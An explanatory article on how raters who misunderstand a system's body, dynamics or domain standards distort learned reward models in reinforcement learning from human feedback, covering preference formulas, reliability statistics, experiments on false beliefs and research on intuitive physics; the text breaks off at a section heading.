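# Human feedback from raters who do not understand the body, dynamics or domain they are judging

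## What a rater needs to know to judge a system

In machine learning, human feedback is people's judgments of a system's behaviour, which developers use to train or test the system. The people who give it, called raters, may score a behaviour, correct it, or say which of two behaviours is better. Developers rely on raters where nobody knows how to write the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people recognise a scrambled egg, but few could define one in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

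Many raters are lay raters, with no training in the system or its field. When they watch a robot scramble an egg, they can see whether the egg is scrambled, but they may not know whether the robot's arm nearly overheated, whether the same motion would work with a fuller pan, or whether a cook would accept the result. They often answer anyway, and their answers go into the training data with everyone else's.

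### How ratings train a system

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari video games, using a loop of three processes that run at the same time. In the first, the agent (the system that acts) plays the game or moves the robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it by trial and error to collect more reward. In the second, a program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recorded behaviour and shows them in pairs to a rater, who picks one, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell". The third process uses all the answers so far to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how raters would judge a behaviour. The agent's reward is this model's prediction.

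Most of the raters were contractors, who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They spent three to five seconds on an average pair and worked through several hundred to several thousand pairs. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the agent relied on the reward model for the rest. This makes the method practical, but it also makes consistent mistakes serious, because an agent may train for hundreds or thousands of hours on whatever the reward model has learned from a few hours of comparisons.

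Developers ask people the same kind of question when they test a finished system. In *RoboArena* (2025), a scheme for comparing robot control programs in the real world, evaluators watch two programs attempt the same task, estimate how far each one got, and say which they preferred. In 11% of the comparisons, the preference did not match the progress estimates. Sometimes the evaluator scored the two programs equally but still preferred one, and sometimes the evaluator preferred the one with the lower score. Preferences evidently reflect more than whether the task got done.

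### A small example and the standard formula

The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a toy game for testing learning algorithms, has the same parts as a larger problem. A player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice. The state is the square where the player stands, so there are 16 states. The actions are left, down, right and up. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal in the far corner and 0 for everything else, including falling into a hole, which ends the game. The dynamics are the rules that determine how an action in one state leads to the next. Here they involve chance because the ice is slippery, so the player moves in the chosen direction one time in three and slides to one side or the other the rest of the time. A trajectory is the record of states and actions over a stretch of play.

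On the standard map, when the player is on the bottom row directly to the left of the goal, the best move is "down", into the edge of the board. Both "down" and "right" reach the goal one time in three. Otherwise, "right" may slide the player up towards the holes in the middle, while "down" can only leave the player in place or slide them left to a safer square. With perfect play afterwards and no limit on the number of moves, the chance of reaching the goal is about 94% after "down" and 90% after "right". A rater who does not know about the ice would mark "down" as a mistake, because "right" looks like the obvious move.

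Raters never state a reward for each step, so the reward model has to work backwards from their choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Take each clip and add up the predicted reward over all its steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return, because it counts only what happens inside the clip. If the two sums are $R_1$ and $R_2$, then

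$$P(\text{rater prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' sums. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues leave out pairs marked "can't tell". They also allow a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses the formula unchanged, and according to *SP3O* (2026) most work in the area still assumes that raters choose by partial return.

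The formula has no term for what the rater knows. The 10% allowance covers accidental wrong answers, which fall on both sides and average out over thousands of answers, but a belief that the ice is not slippery biases every answer in the same direction. Scoring clips by partial return also rewards luck, because a clip in which the player makes a poor move and slides into the goal scores higher than one in which the player makes the best move and slides away. Christiano and colleagues in effect told contractors to judge this way, with the instruction "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

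The alternatives demand more knowledge from the rater. Knox and colleagues prefer a formula based on regret, which is how far each action in the clip falls short of the best action available. To answer that way, a rater has to recognise good play, which Knox and colleagues concede is less likely when the rater has less expertise. The formula in *SP3O* demands less knowledge than regret does, but the rater must still understand how situations unfold under the agent's current behaviour.

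### Why developers ask people without training

Lay raters are cheap, quick and plentiful. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the 2017 US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for one Atari training run. In surgical training, reviewers have long scored recordings of operations, but the surgeons who could do this are few and are busy operating. Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) report in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* that a single video can collect several hundred ratings from an online crowd in a couple of hours.

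A better reason to use lay raters, for some tasks, is that the work is for them. A householder's opinion of a tidy kitchen counts even if a roboticist disagrees. *Video-Based Communication Assessment of Physician Error Disclosure Skills by Crowdsourced Laypeople* concerns how doctors tell patients about a medical error, where a layperson's reaction is close to what matters. Volunteers who had suffered medical harm were more reliable judges, but a large training programme would soon run out of them. Getting the most reliable scores from the crowdsourced raters meant dropping 17 of the 59.

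### Body, dynamics and the standards of the field

A rater has an internal model of the system, a set of beliefs that may be true or false. This model can have gaps in three places.

One thing a rater needs to know is the agent's body, meaning the joints, motors and sensors through which it acts, and their limits. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged robot carrying 3 kg under two controllers that followed commands about equally well. With one, the motors overheated and the robot stopped within about seven minutes, while with the other it walked for more than 27 minutes. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026) points out that motor temperatures barely change over a few seconds, so a short clip gives a lay rater almost nothing to tell the two controllers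 apart by. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalty on large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, from their simulated robot tasks because a person watching cannot see torque.

A rater also needs to know the system's dynamics. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that slowly runs out of air. A rater who does not know this will probably think the submarine is wasting time when it stops shooting and heads for the surface.

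Last, a rater needs to know the standard by which practitioners judge the work. When removing a gallbladder, for example, a surgeon should reach what the profession calls the critical view of safety before cutting the attached duct and artery. *Cholec80-CVS*, an open dataset of annotated operations, lists three conditions for this view: only two structures visibly connect to the gallbladder, its lower third is free of the liver, and the triangle of tissue around the duct and artery is clear. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule exists because most bile duct injuries happen when a surgeon mistakes the main duct for the one to cut. In six of the 41 operations it covers, the surgeon could not reach the view and removed only part of the gallbladder. That was the safe way to finish by the field's standard, but a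 lay viewer might well call it a botched job.

### Bad answers with other causes

A rater's answer may differ from an expert's for reasons other than ignorance, and more knowledge does not fix those. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) distinguish a rater who lacks the competence to judge a behaviour from one who did not see all of it, like the raters who thought a simulated robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. In an experiment in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), five of the seven volunteers were graduate students. One volunteer judged how fast simulated robots were running by how soon they left the picture, but the robots ran in slightly different directions. The volunteer picked the wrong robot and needed a wider camera angle to judge correctly.

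Raters also stop paying attention. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) asked people who compared robot videos to write a reason for each choice, partly to keep them engaged, and found that the choices became more accurate.

Some raters understand the system but want something the score does not measure. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot behaviour with each clip's true score printed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other movement looked clumsy or roundabout. Their choices alone do not show whether they understood the robot. Perhaps they cared about grace and the score left it out, in which case the score needs correcting. Or perhaps that body moves best in a way that looks clumsy to a human, and they did not know it.

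Experiments tend to skip this difficulty when they replace people with scripted raters, which are programs that answer from a known reward function. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives each simulated user its own tastes and adds five kinds of error: short-sightedness, randomness, mistakes, skipped pairs and ties. None of the five represents a rater who is sure of something false about the system.

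### Measuring whether raters agree

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same answer. Two raters who match on eight pairs out of ten have 80% agreement. But two people guessing between two clips would match half the time, so McHugh, in a tutorial for clinical researchers, advises also reporting Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by guessing, and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the two raters above, it is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. McHugh also interprets percentage agreement as the percentage of the data that is correct, which does not follow, because two raters who both mistakenly think the ice is not slippery will agree on the wrong answer, "right".

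Where experts have scored the same clips, researchers can compute the correlation between lay and expert scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but it is not affected by a constant gap between them. If lay raters give every surgeon exactly five points more than the experts do, the correlation is perfect even though the two groups never give the same score. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, therefore prefer the intraclass correlation, which can take such gaps into account.

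*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes the intraclass correlation as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For ratings of clips, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the clips. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. Koo and Li suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent, though they add that no standard threshold exists. A low value can also mean that the clips were similar.

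It matters a great deal whether a published figure describes one rater or the average of many. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, give the formula for the average of $k$ raters:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{clips}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{clips}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters and noise}}/k}$$

If a single lay rater has a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten such raters has a reliability of 0.81 and the average of thirty has 0.93. Koo and Li's scale classes 0.3 as poor and 0.93 as excellent, although the individual raters know no more than before. The higher figure means that another thirty people of the same kind would produce nearly the same averages. If none of the sixty has heard of the critical view of safety, both groups can give a high score to a surgeon who cut without first achieving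 it.

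## How a false belief about the system changes a rater's answer

A rater who does not know that the ice in *Frozen Lake* is slippery may mark "down" as a mistake. The program that learns from this answer receives a preference for "right" over "down" without the belief behind it, and has to find a reward that explains the preference.

### The matched-dynamics assumption

Most methods for learning a reward from feedback assume that the rater judges behaviour by the system's true dynamics, the same ones that the learner (the program that fits the reward) uses. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) call this the matched-dynamics assumption in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, and they note that researchers often make it without realising. Under this assumption, a strange answer can only mean that the rater wants something strange or was careless. Suppose raters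 avoid a shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous. A learner that treats the shortcut as safe will infer that they prefer long routes.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. Because the left side is actually a dead end, a learner with the correct map cannot explain this choice as a route to the treasure, and it infers a large reward at the left edge. An agent trained on that reward would go to the dead end instead of the treasure.

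In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied methods that infer a reward from how a person acts. They concluded that a very mild mistake about how actions relate to what the person wants can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that many of the standard formulas lose their guarantees if the assumed dynamics are wrong by any amount. These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but not how often a learner would infer one. Restricting what the reward may look like sometimes avoids the problem.

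Simulations give some idea of the typical damage. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people who made decisions with various faults. The learner either knew the fault or assumed an ordinary, slightly noisy decision-maker, and the wrong assumption did far more harm than the faults themselves. One short-sighted simulated person walked to a nearby reward because the better one was out of view. A learner that assumed normal foresight inferred that the distant reward could not be worth much more.

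### Where a belief enters the formula

Raters look ahead when they compare clips, so their beliefs about what happens next can change their choices. Those beliefs would not matter if raters chose by partial return, which counts only the reward inside the clip. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight at the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but is only scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would presumably choose the second.

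The regret formula allows for this foresight. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it plays perfectly, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then plays perfectly. The difference, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, is called the advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, and a clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, the formula is

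$$P(\text{rater prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{\alpha \sum_{1} A^*(s,a)}}{e^{\alpha \sum_{1} A^*(s,a)} + e^{\alpha \sum_{2} A^*(s,a)}}$$

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The scale factor $\alpha$ sets how consistently the rater picks the better clip. In words, the rater tends to choose the clip whose actions fall less short of the best available.

Knox and colleagues compared the two formulas on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who judged clips of a delivery van in a grid-shaped town. They measured prediction error on a scale where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Before judging the clips, these people had driven the van themselves on practice maps that taught the rules one or two at a time, and the researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test. The result therefore supports the regret formula for raters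 who know how the system works.

For raters who do not, $A^*$ is the wrong quantity, because it contains the true dynamics and perfect play. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace it with the advantage as the rater imagines it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Write $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that the rater expects of the agent. Their belief-based formula is then

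$$P(\text{rater prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{\alpha \sum_{1} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a)}}{e^{\alpha \sum_{1} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a)} + e^{\alpha \sum_{2} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a)}}$$

The rater now favours the clip whose actions would turn out better if the agent carried on as the rater expects. Dandekar and colleagues had in mind beliefs about the agent's skill, such as whether a car driving along a cliff edge will stay on the road. A false belief about the dynamics also distorts the rater's estimate of how the actions would turn out. Someone who thinks the ice is firm misjudges the value of each move, however well they expect the player to play.

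### A risky move and a safe one

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe move and a risky one. Let the safe move be worth 0, and let the risky move end in +10 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. If the chance of failure is $q$, the risky move is worth

$$10(1-q) - 10q = 10 - 20q$$

on average. A rater who believes that $q$ is 0.1 values it at +8. If $q$ is really 0.7, it is worth −4.

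Both moves start from the same state, so their advantages differ by the same amount as their values. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the rater prefers the risky move with probability $1/(1+e^{-8})$, or about 0.9997. A rater with the same goals and the same $\alpha$ who knew the true odds would prefer it with probability $1/(1+e^{4})$, or about 0.018.

Suppose a learner uses the true $q$ of 0.7 and assumes that the raters use it too. To fit their choice of the risky move 99.97% of the time, the learner needs a reward that makes the move worth +8. One such reward keeps failure at −10 and raises success from +10 to +50. Another keeps success at +10 and raises failure to about +7, which would mean that the raters like failure nearly as much as success. Nothing in their answers rules this out. Shaheen and colleagues cite a 2020 result of this kind by Ze Gong and Yu Zhang, who showed that ignoring a person's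 false beliefs can lead a learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

A learner that uses partial return makes a simpler mistake. If the clips end before the outcome, it attributes the whole difference to the moves themselves and scores the risky move 8 points higher than the safe one. The trained agent then makes the risky move every time and loses 4 points on average.

Too much caution also lowers the agent's score. If $q$ is 0.1 but the raters believe it is 0.7, they choose the safe move 98% of the time, and an agent that obeys them gives up 8 points on every attempt. This loss is twice as large as the one from the opposite mistake, and it is harder to notice because the agent never fails.

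Some false beliefs do little harm. The two moves are equally good at $q = 0.5$, so a rater who puts the risk at 0.6 when it is 0.7 still usually prefers the safe move. To do much harm, a belief has to be wrong enough to change which option looks better, and a smaller error is enough when the options are close.

### Why more raters do not help

Collecting more answers, the usual remedy for unreliable ones, does not correct a false belief that the raters share. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible raters would prefer clip 1, and a developer asks $m$ of them, chosen at random. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that the share of the sample that prefers clip 1 is an unbiased estimate of $p$, with variance $p(1-p)/m$, so the estimate approaches $p$ as $m$ grows. The paper calls $p$ the ground truth, which is reasonable if the question is which clip people like. If the question is which move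 is safer, $p$ is only the popular opinion. Ten thousand raters who believe that failure is unlikely will give a very precise estimate of that opinion, with 99.97% preferring the risky move.

Accidental mistakes have a different effect from false beliefs. Suppose every rater knows that the safe move is better but presses the wrong button 30% of the time. A majority vote of 25 such raters is wrong less than 2% of the time. Accidents still affect a fitted reward model by making preferences look weaker. If one informed rater in five clicks at random, the share choosing the risky move rises from 1.8% to about 11%. The formula then gives a difference of 2 points between the moves, when the true difference is 4. But random clicking can only push the share towards 50%, so it cannot make the worse move appear better, and an allowance for random answers, like the one Christiano and colleagues used,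 can correct for it.

In practice, often only some raters will hold the false belief. If 30% hold it and the rest know the true odds, raters choose the risky move in about 31% of all answers. The safe move still scores higher, but its lead under the formula falls to 0.8 points. Once about 49% of raters hold the false belief, the risky move scores higher.

For numerical scores, the same point follows from a formula for the variance of an average. If each rater's error has variance 1 and any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ raters has an error variance of

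$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of raters does no better than two independent ones. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for data labelled by both people and language models, starts from this problem. Language models that act as judges often share training data and biases, so ten of their verdicts may contain much less evidence than ten independent ones. Even when its judges agree, *JABER* allows for a possible shared bias in deciding whether another check is worthwhile.

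The usual measures of reliability don't detect a shared false belief either. If all the raters hold it, they score the same clips too high, which adds to the differences between clips, so the intraclass correlation can even go up.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared random noise with systematic bias in simulation. Its programs learned to predict human preferences from several judges' scores, after the researchers had corrupted some of the preferences. The programs explained more than half of the variation when 30% of the preferences had random noise, but less than 40% when half had systematic bias. The comparison is loose because the levels of corruption differ. The bias was also a mild kind, with raters scoring everything up to two points too high or too low. An offset like that would cancel out in a pairwise comparison, but a false belief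 about the ice would not.

### An experiment on slippery ground

All of this assumes that raters use their beliefs about the dynamics when they answer. Shaheen and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised experiment with 211 people. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route across a 6-by-12 grid of tiles to fetch a cookie without falling into a hole. On stable ground, Elfie can safely walk beside the holes. On slippery ground, a tile next to a hole sends her towards it one time in three, so a longer route away from the holes is better.

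The researchers needed to change what people believed about the ground without changing the goal. They showed everyone two landscapes, one of dry grass and one of ice and snow, and then assigned each person to one of them at random. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and on a route well away from them, and drew a route of their own. Each person then received one of two messages, again assigned at random. One described stable ground on which "cliff edges are completely safe", and the other warned of extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Neither message recommended a route. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so they could not check by watching whether the message was true.

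After rating the risk of slipping again, participants gave three types of feedback in random order. They chose between two routes, corrected a planned route by dragging points on it, and intervened in a plan by placing obstacles that forced Elfie to replan from there. For each type, the researchers scored how closely the resulting routes resembled good routes for slippery ground rather than good routes for stable ground.

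They then used a mediation analysis, which divides the message's effect into a part that goes through the measured belief and a remainder. The first part, called the indirect effect, is the product of two estimates: how much the message changed the rated risk of slipping, and how strongly that rating predicted cautious feedback after controlling for the message. The scores are in standard deviations, and a negative effect means the "safe" message made people less worried or less cautious.

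| | Grass landscape | Ice landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "safe" message on rated risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Link between rated risk and cautious feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect through belief (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Remaining direct effect of the message | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Both intervals exclude zero. The change in belief accounts for a little over half of the message's total effect on feedback with the grass landscape and about a third with the ice landscape. The difference between the two indirect effects may be due to chance, since its interval (−0.641 to 0.102) includes zero.

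The pattern was much the same for comparisons, corrections and interventions, with no significant differences in the effect of the message or in the link between belief and feedback. This gives developers no reason to expect that switching from comparisons to corrections would solve the problem, though it does not prove that the three types of feedback are equally vulnerable.

The experiment gives strong evidence that the message affected feedback, because participants were randomly assigned to read different versions. The evidence that it did so by changing their beliefs is weaker. The researchers could not assign beliefs at random, and a nervous person might both rate the risk highly and plan careful routes. The ratings and routes collected before the message correct for some of this. The large direct effects may have arisen because a single five-point question captures a belief poorly,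 or because some participants simply did what the message seemed to recommend. Shaheen and colleagues worded the messages as descriptions to avoid that, though a sentence saying that cliff edges are completely safe comes close to advice.

They also concede that they used a toy world and a drastic manipulation, since few raters of a real robot will have just read that the floor is perfectly safe or extremely dangerous. Almost all the participants came from one American university, and their average age was 20. Participants never saw the consequences of a plan. In practice, a rater who watches the agent may notice that the ground is firm. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching is enough, because a cautious rater may keep stopping the agent before it can try the move that would prove the belief wrong.

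### An experiment on confidence in a car

A rater who understands driving can still misjudge a self-driving car. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that earlier studies had found that a robot's competence affects people's trust and expectations, but had not examined whether those impressions change the feedback people give. Dandekar and colleagues examined this using videos of a simulated self-driving car.

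Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw no video beforehand. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, and both clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time. One clip showed a faster manoeuvre that could end badly if the car performed it imperfectly, and the other showed a slower one that left more room for error. In one pair, for instance, the car either overtakes a slow vehicle on a single-lane road or stays behind it. Whether the overtaking looks like good driving depends partly on whether the viewer trusts the car to get back into its lane.

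The videos changed what people thought of the car. When asked which skills it still needed to learn, people who had seen the crash expressed more concern about safety in their comments than those who had seen the good driving, as scored by the language model GPT-4. They also had a stronger preference for the cautious clips (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). This effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Leaving ties aside, this means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about 65% of the time.

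This evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-value. The study recruited 259 people, but only 146 passed the attention checks, which required them to say with extreme confidence that they strongly preferred normal driving to a crash and to running a red light. The researchers then removed eight more at random to leave 46 in each group, and analysed only the answers given with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues defend this filtering by arguing that hesitant answers from online participants often come from people who are rushing or have lost interest, and they note that their statistical tests were conservative. But participants rated their confidence after watching the videos. A video may have changed which pairs they felt sure about as well as which clip they preferred, and a conservative test does not correct for that.

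The control group did not differ significantly from the group that saw the crash (p = 0.229) or the group that saw good driving (p = 0.847). The experiment therefore shows that two opposite videos can lead raters to different answers, but it is weaker evidence of how far ordinary raters, who have seen neither, are from an accurate view of the car. Still, the participants were mostly experienced drivers judging a familiar activity, and one short video was enough to produce a difference. Dandekar and colleagues take this as a reason to show raters how the system currently behaves before asking for their preferences.

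### What a false belief costs the trained agent

Neither experiment trained an agent on the answers it collected. To test how wrong answers affect the agent, Dandekar and colleagues used scripted raters in a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent was clumsy, with a fixed probability of making a random move instead of its chosen one. The scripted raters assumed a degree of clumsiness, which could be right or wrong, and compared clips by the belief-based formula. The table gives the agent's average total reward after training.

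| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The best result in each column is in bold. In three of the four columns, it came from raters whose belief was correct. The exception is the agent that made 10% random moves, which did twice as well under raters who believed it made none. When the agent made many random moves, raters who assumed perfect control taught it to walk close to the cliffs, and it often fell off.

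A perfectly controlled agent lost more than three quarters of its reward when raters wrongly assumed that 30% of its moves were random, whereas the clumsiest agent lost only about one point when raters assumed perfect control. A larger error was not always worse. The clumsiest agent lost more when raters assumed 10% random moves than when they assumed none. The scripted raters followed the belief-based formula exactly, so the table shows what false beliefs would do if people answered that way.

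Apart from the exception in the second column, the results fit an argument about what raters ought to believe. The regret formula is based on raters assuming that the agent will play perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge by how well the agent will actually perform after training, because they can influence what it does now but cannot guarantee how well it will continue. Assuming perfect play is right if developers can collect unlimited error-free comparisons and the agent is capable of perfect play. Otherwise, a rater who assumes it may recommend the cliff road for a car that cannot stay in its lane.

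Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the value a rater assigns to one action in one state and the value under an accurate belief. Let $J$ be the total reward an agent can expect, and let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor by which each later step counts for less. Then

$$J_{\text{false belief}} \ge J_{\text{accurate belief}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

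With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the agent can lose up to ten times $\delta$. In the worst case, the agent keeps returning to the one state where the rater was wrong. If the rater is wrong in several places, the largest gap replaces $\delta$.

The risky move shows how loose the limit can be. The rater valued it at +8 when it was worth −4, so $\delta$ is 12 and the limit allows a loss of 120, but the agent loses only 4. A refined version of the limit weights each error by how often the trained agent visits the state. If the agent faces the choice only once, at the start, the refined limit is 12. This version is more useful to someone running a rating project because it implies that a false belief about something the agent does constantly deserves more attention than one that causes an equally large error about a rare event.

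The proof relies on strong conditions. Each clip must be a single step, and raters must always choose the option they believe is better. The agent must store a separate choice for every state, as in a lookup table, and training must produce an agent that follows every preference. Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to inconsistent raters, but offer this version as a rough guide to how performance declines. They have no such limit for neural networks, which most current systems use. In a network, the same parameters govern behaviour in many states, so a mistaken answer about a patch of ice can also change how the agent walks on dry ground.

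## What people can judge by watching something move

Shaheen and colleagues doubted that raters would lose a false belief about an agent just by watching it. How much raters can learn by watching depends partly on how well people judge physical properties from movement. Psychologists have tested this with balls, wheels, pendulums and boxes, checking people's answers against the laws of mechanics. Their results help predict which questions about a moving machine an untrained viewer can answer.

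### One property at a time

Proffitt and Gilden (1989), in *Understanding natural dynamics*, argued that people judging a physical event can use only one noticeable piece of information. People do fairly well when the right answer depends on a single piece, but when it depends on combining two, they tend to pick one and ignore the other.

Whether one piece is enough depends on the kind of motion. Sometimes all that matters about an object is the path of its centre of mass, so a physicist can treat it as a point. In other cases its shape, its orientation or the distribution of its mass also matters, and physicists then call it an extended body. The same object can be either. Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, use the example of a wheel. Air resistance aside, all wheels dropped from the same height fall in the same way. On a ramp, however, a wheel's acceleration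 depends on where its mass is:

$$a = \frac{g \sin\theta}{1+k}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration of free fall, $\theta$ is the angle of the slope, and $k$ is larger when the mass lies further from the axle. For a solid disk $k$ is ½, and for a thin rim it is 1. A rim rolls down more slowly because more of the energy from its descent goes into spinning it. If a rim takes 2 seconds to reach the bottom, a disk takes about 1.73. The wheel's total mass and radius make no difference.

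*Understanding wheel dynamics* (Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan, 1990) reports five experiments on what people know about how wheels roll. People saw pairs of wheels that differed in radius, mass or distribution of mass, and were asked which would reach the bottom of a ramp first or whether they would tie. According to *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays* (Proffitt and Kaiser, 1991), people were unsure about radius and mass, which don't affect the result. They generally agreed, wrongly, that a disk and a rim would tie, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the worst answers.

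Experience with wheels or training in physics did not help much. Bicycle racers made mistakes similar to those of undergraduates, and so did 20 high-school physics teachers. The teachers could work out the answer if they had time and something to write on, but their immediate impressions were no better than their students'. University physicists did no better in a less formal test that required quick answers without equations. With only 20 teachers, the test could have missed a small advantage. Still, hiring engineers may not fix ratings, because an engineer who judges a pair of clips in a few seconds, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did, has no time to calculate.

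### When seeing the motion helps

People can sometimes recognise correct motion when they see it, which makes these failures matter less. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories in the presence and absence of motion*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) used a well-known problem about the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. The ball goes straight, but many people predict that it will keep curving. Adults were better at picking out the natural path when they saw the ball move than when they saw still pictures.

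Proffitt and Kaiser explain this kind of improvement using the example of a pendulum whose string breaks at the top of its swing. The weight is motionless at that instant, so it drops straight down. Most people who get this wrong on paper draw it flying off along a curve. In an animation, they can see that the swing has ended before the fall begins, and the curved path looks impossible.

Watching an event can help people judge it when two properties matter, if they matter at different times. Suppose a toy boat carrying a steel bolt floats in a fish tank, and someone moves the bolt from the boat to the water. While the bolt is in the boat, its weight matters, because it displaces its own weight of water. Once it sinks, it displaces only its own volume, which is about an eighth as much, so the water level falls. Most people said the level would stay the same. The researchers then built a tank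 in which they could secretly raise or lower the water as the bolt went in. People who watched thought the natural outcome looked right and the outcome they had predicted looked rigged.

Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, concluded that animation produces accurate intuitions when only one dimension of information is relevant. The benefit disappears when more than one is relevant, or when the display removes or degrades the information about movement.

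Proffitt and Kaiser describe how viewers misjudged an animated satellite that opened or closed its solar panels as it spun in space. Opening the panels should slow the spin, just as a twirling skater slows down by stretching out their arms. Viewers had to say whether each outcome was natural or needed some unseen force. When the panels opened, viewers rejected only the versions in which the satellite stopped or reversed direction. They accepted versions in which it kept the same speed, slowed by the wrong amount or even sped up.

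People can tell different spinning speeds apart almost as well as different straight-line speeds, so poor perception of rotation does not explain this difficulty. Proffitt and Kaiser suggest that people use rotation mainly to recognise what an object is, and use the path of its centre to judge where it is going. A viewer may therefore see that one robot turned faster than another but be unable to tell whether the turn nearly tipped it over.

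People can also misjudge the motion of objects treated as points. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, found that up to half of their participants wrongly believed that a ball continues to accelerate after leaving the thrower's hand. The mistake persisted in computer animations when the ball left at a shallow angle. Another error is to consider an irrelevant property. *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion* reports that people expect relatively heavy objects to fall much faster than light ones. Proffitt and Gilden had anticipated this second kind of error, in which someone mistakes a simple motion for a complicated one.

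### Two rules of thumb for weight

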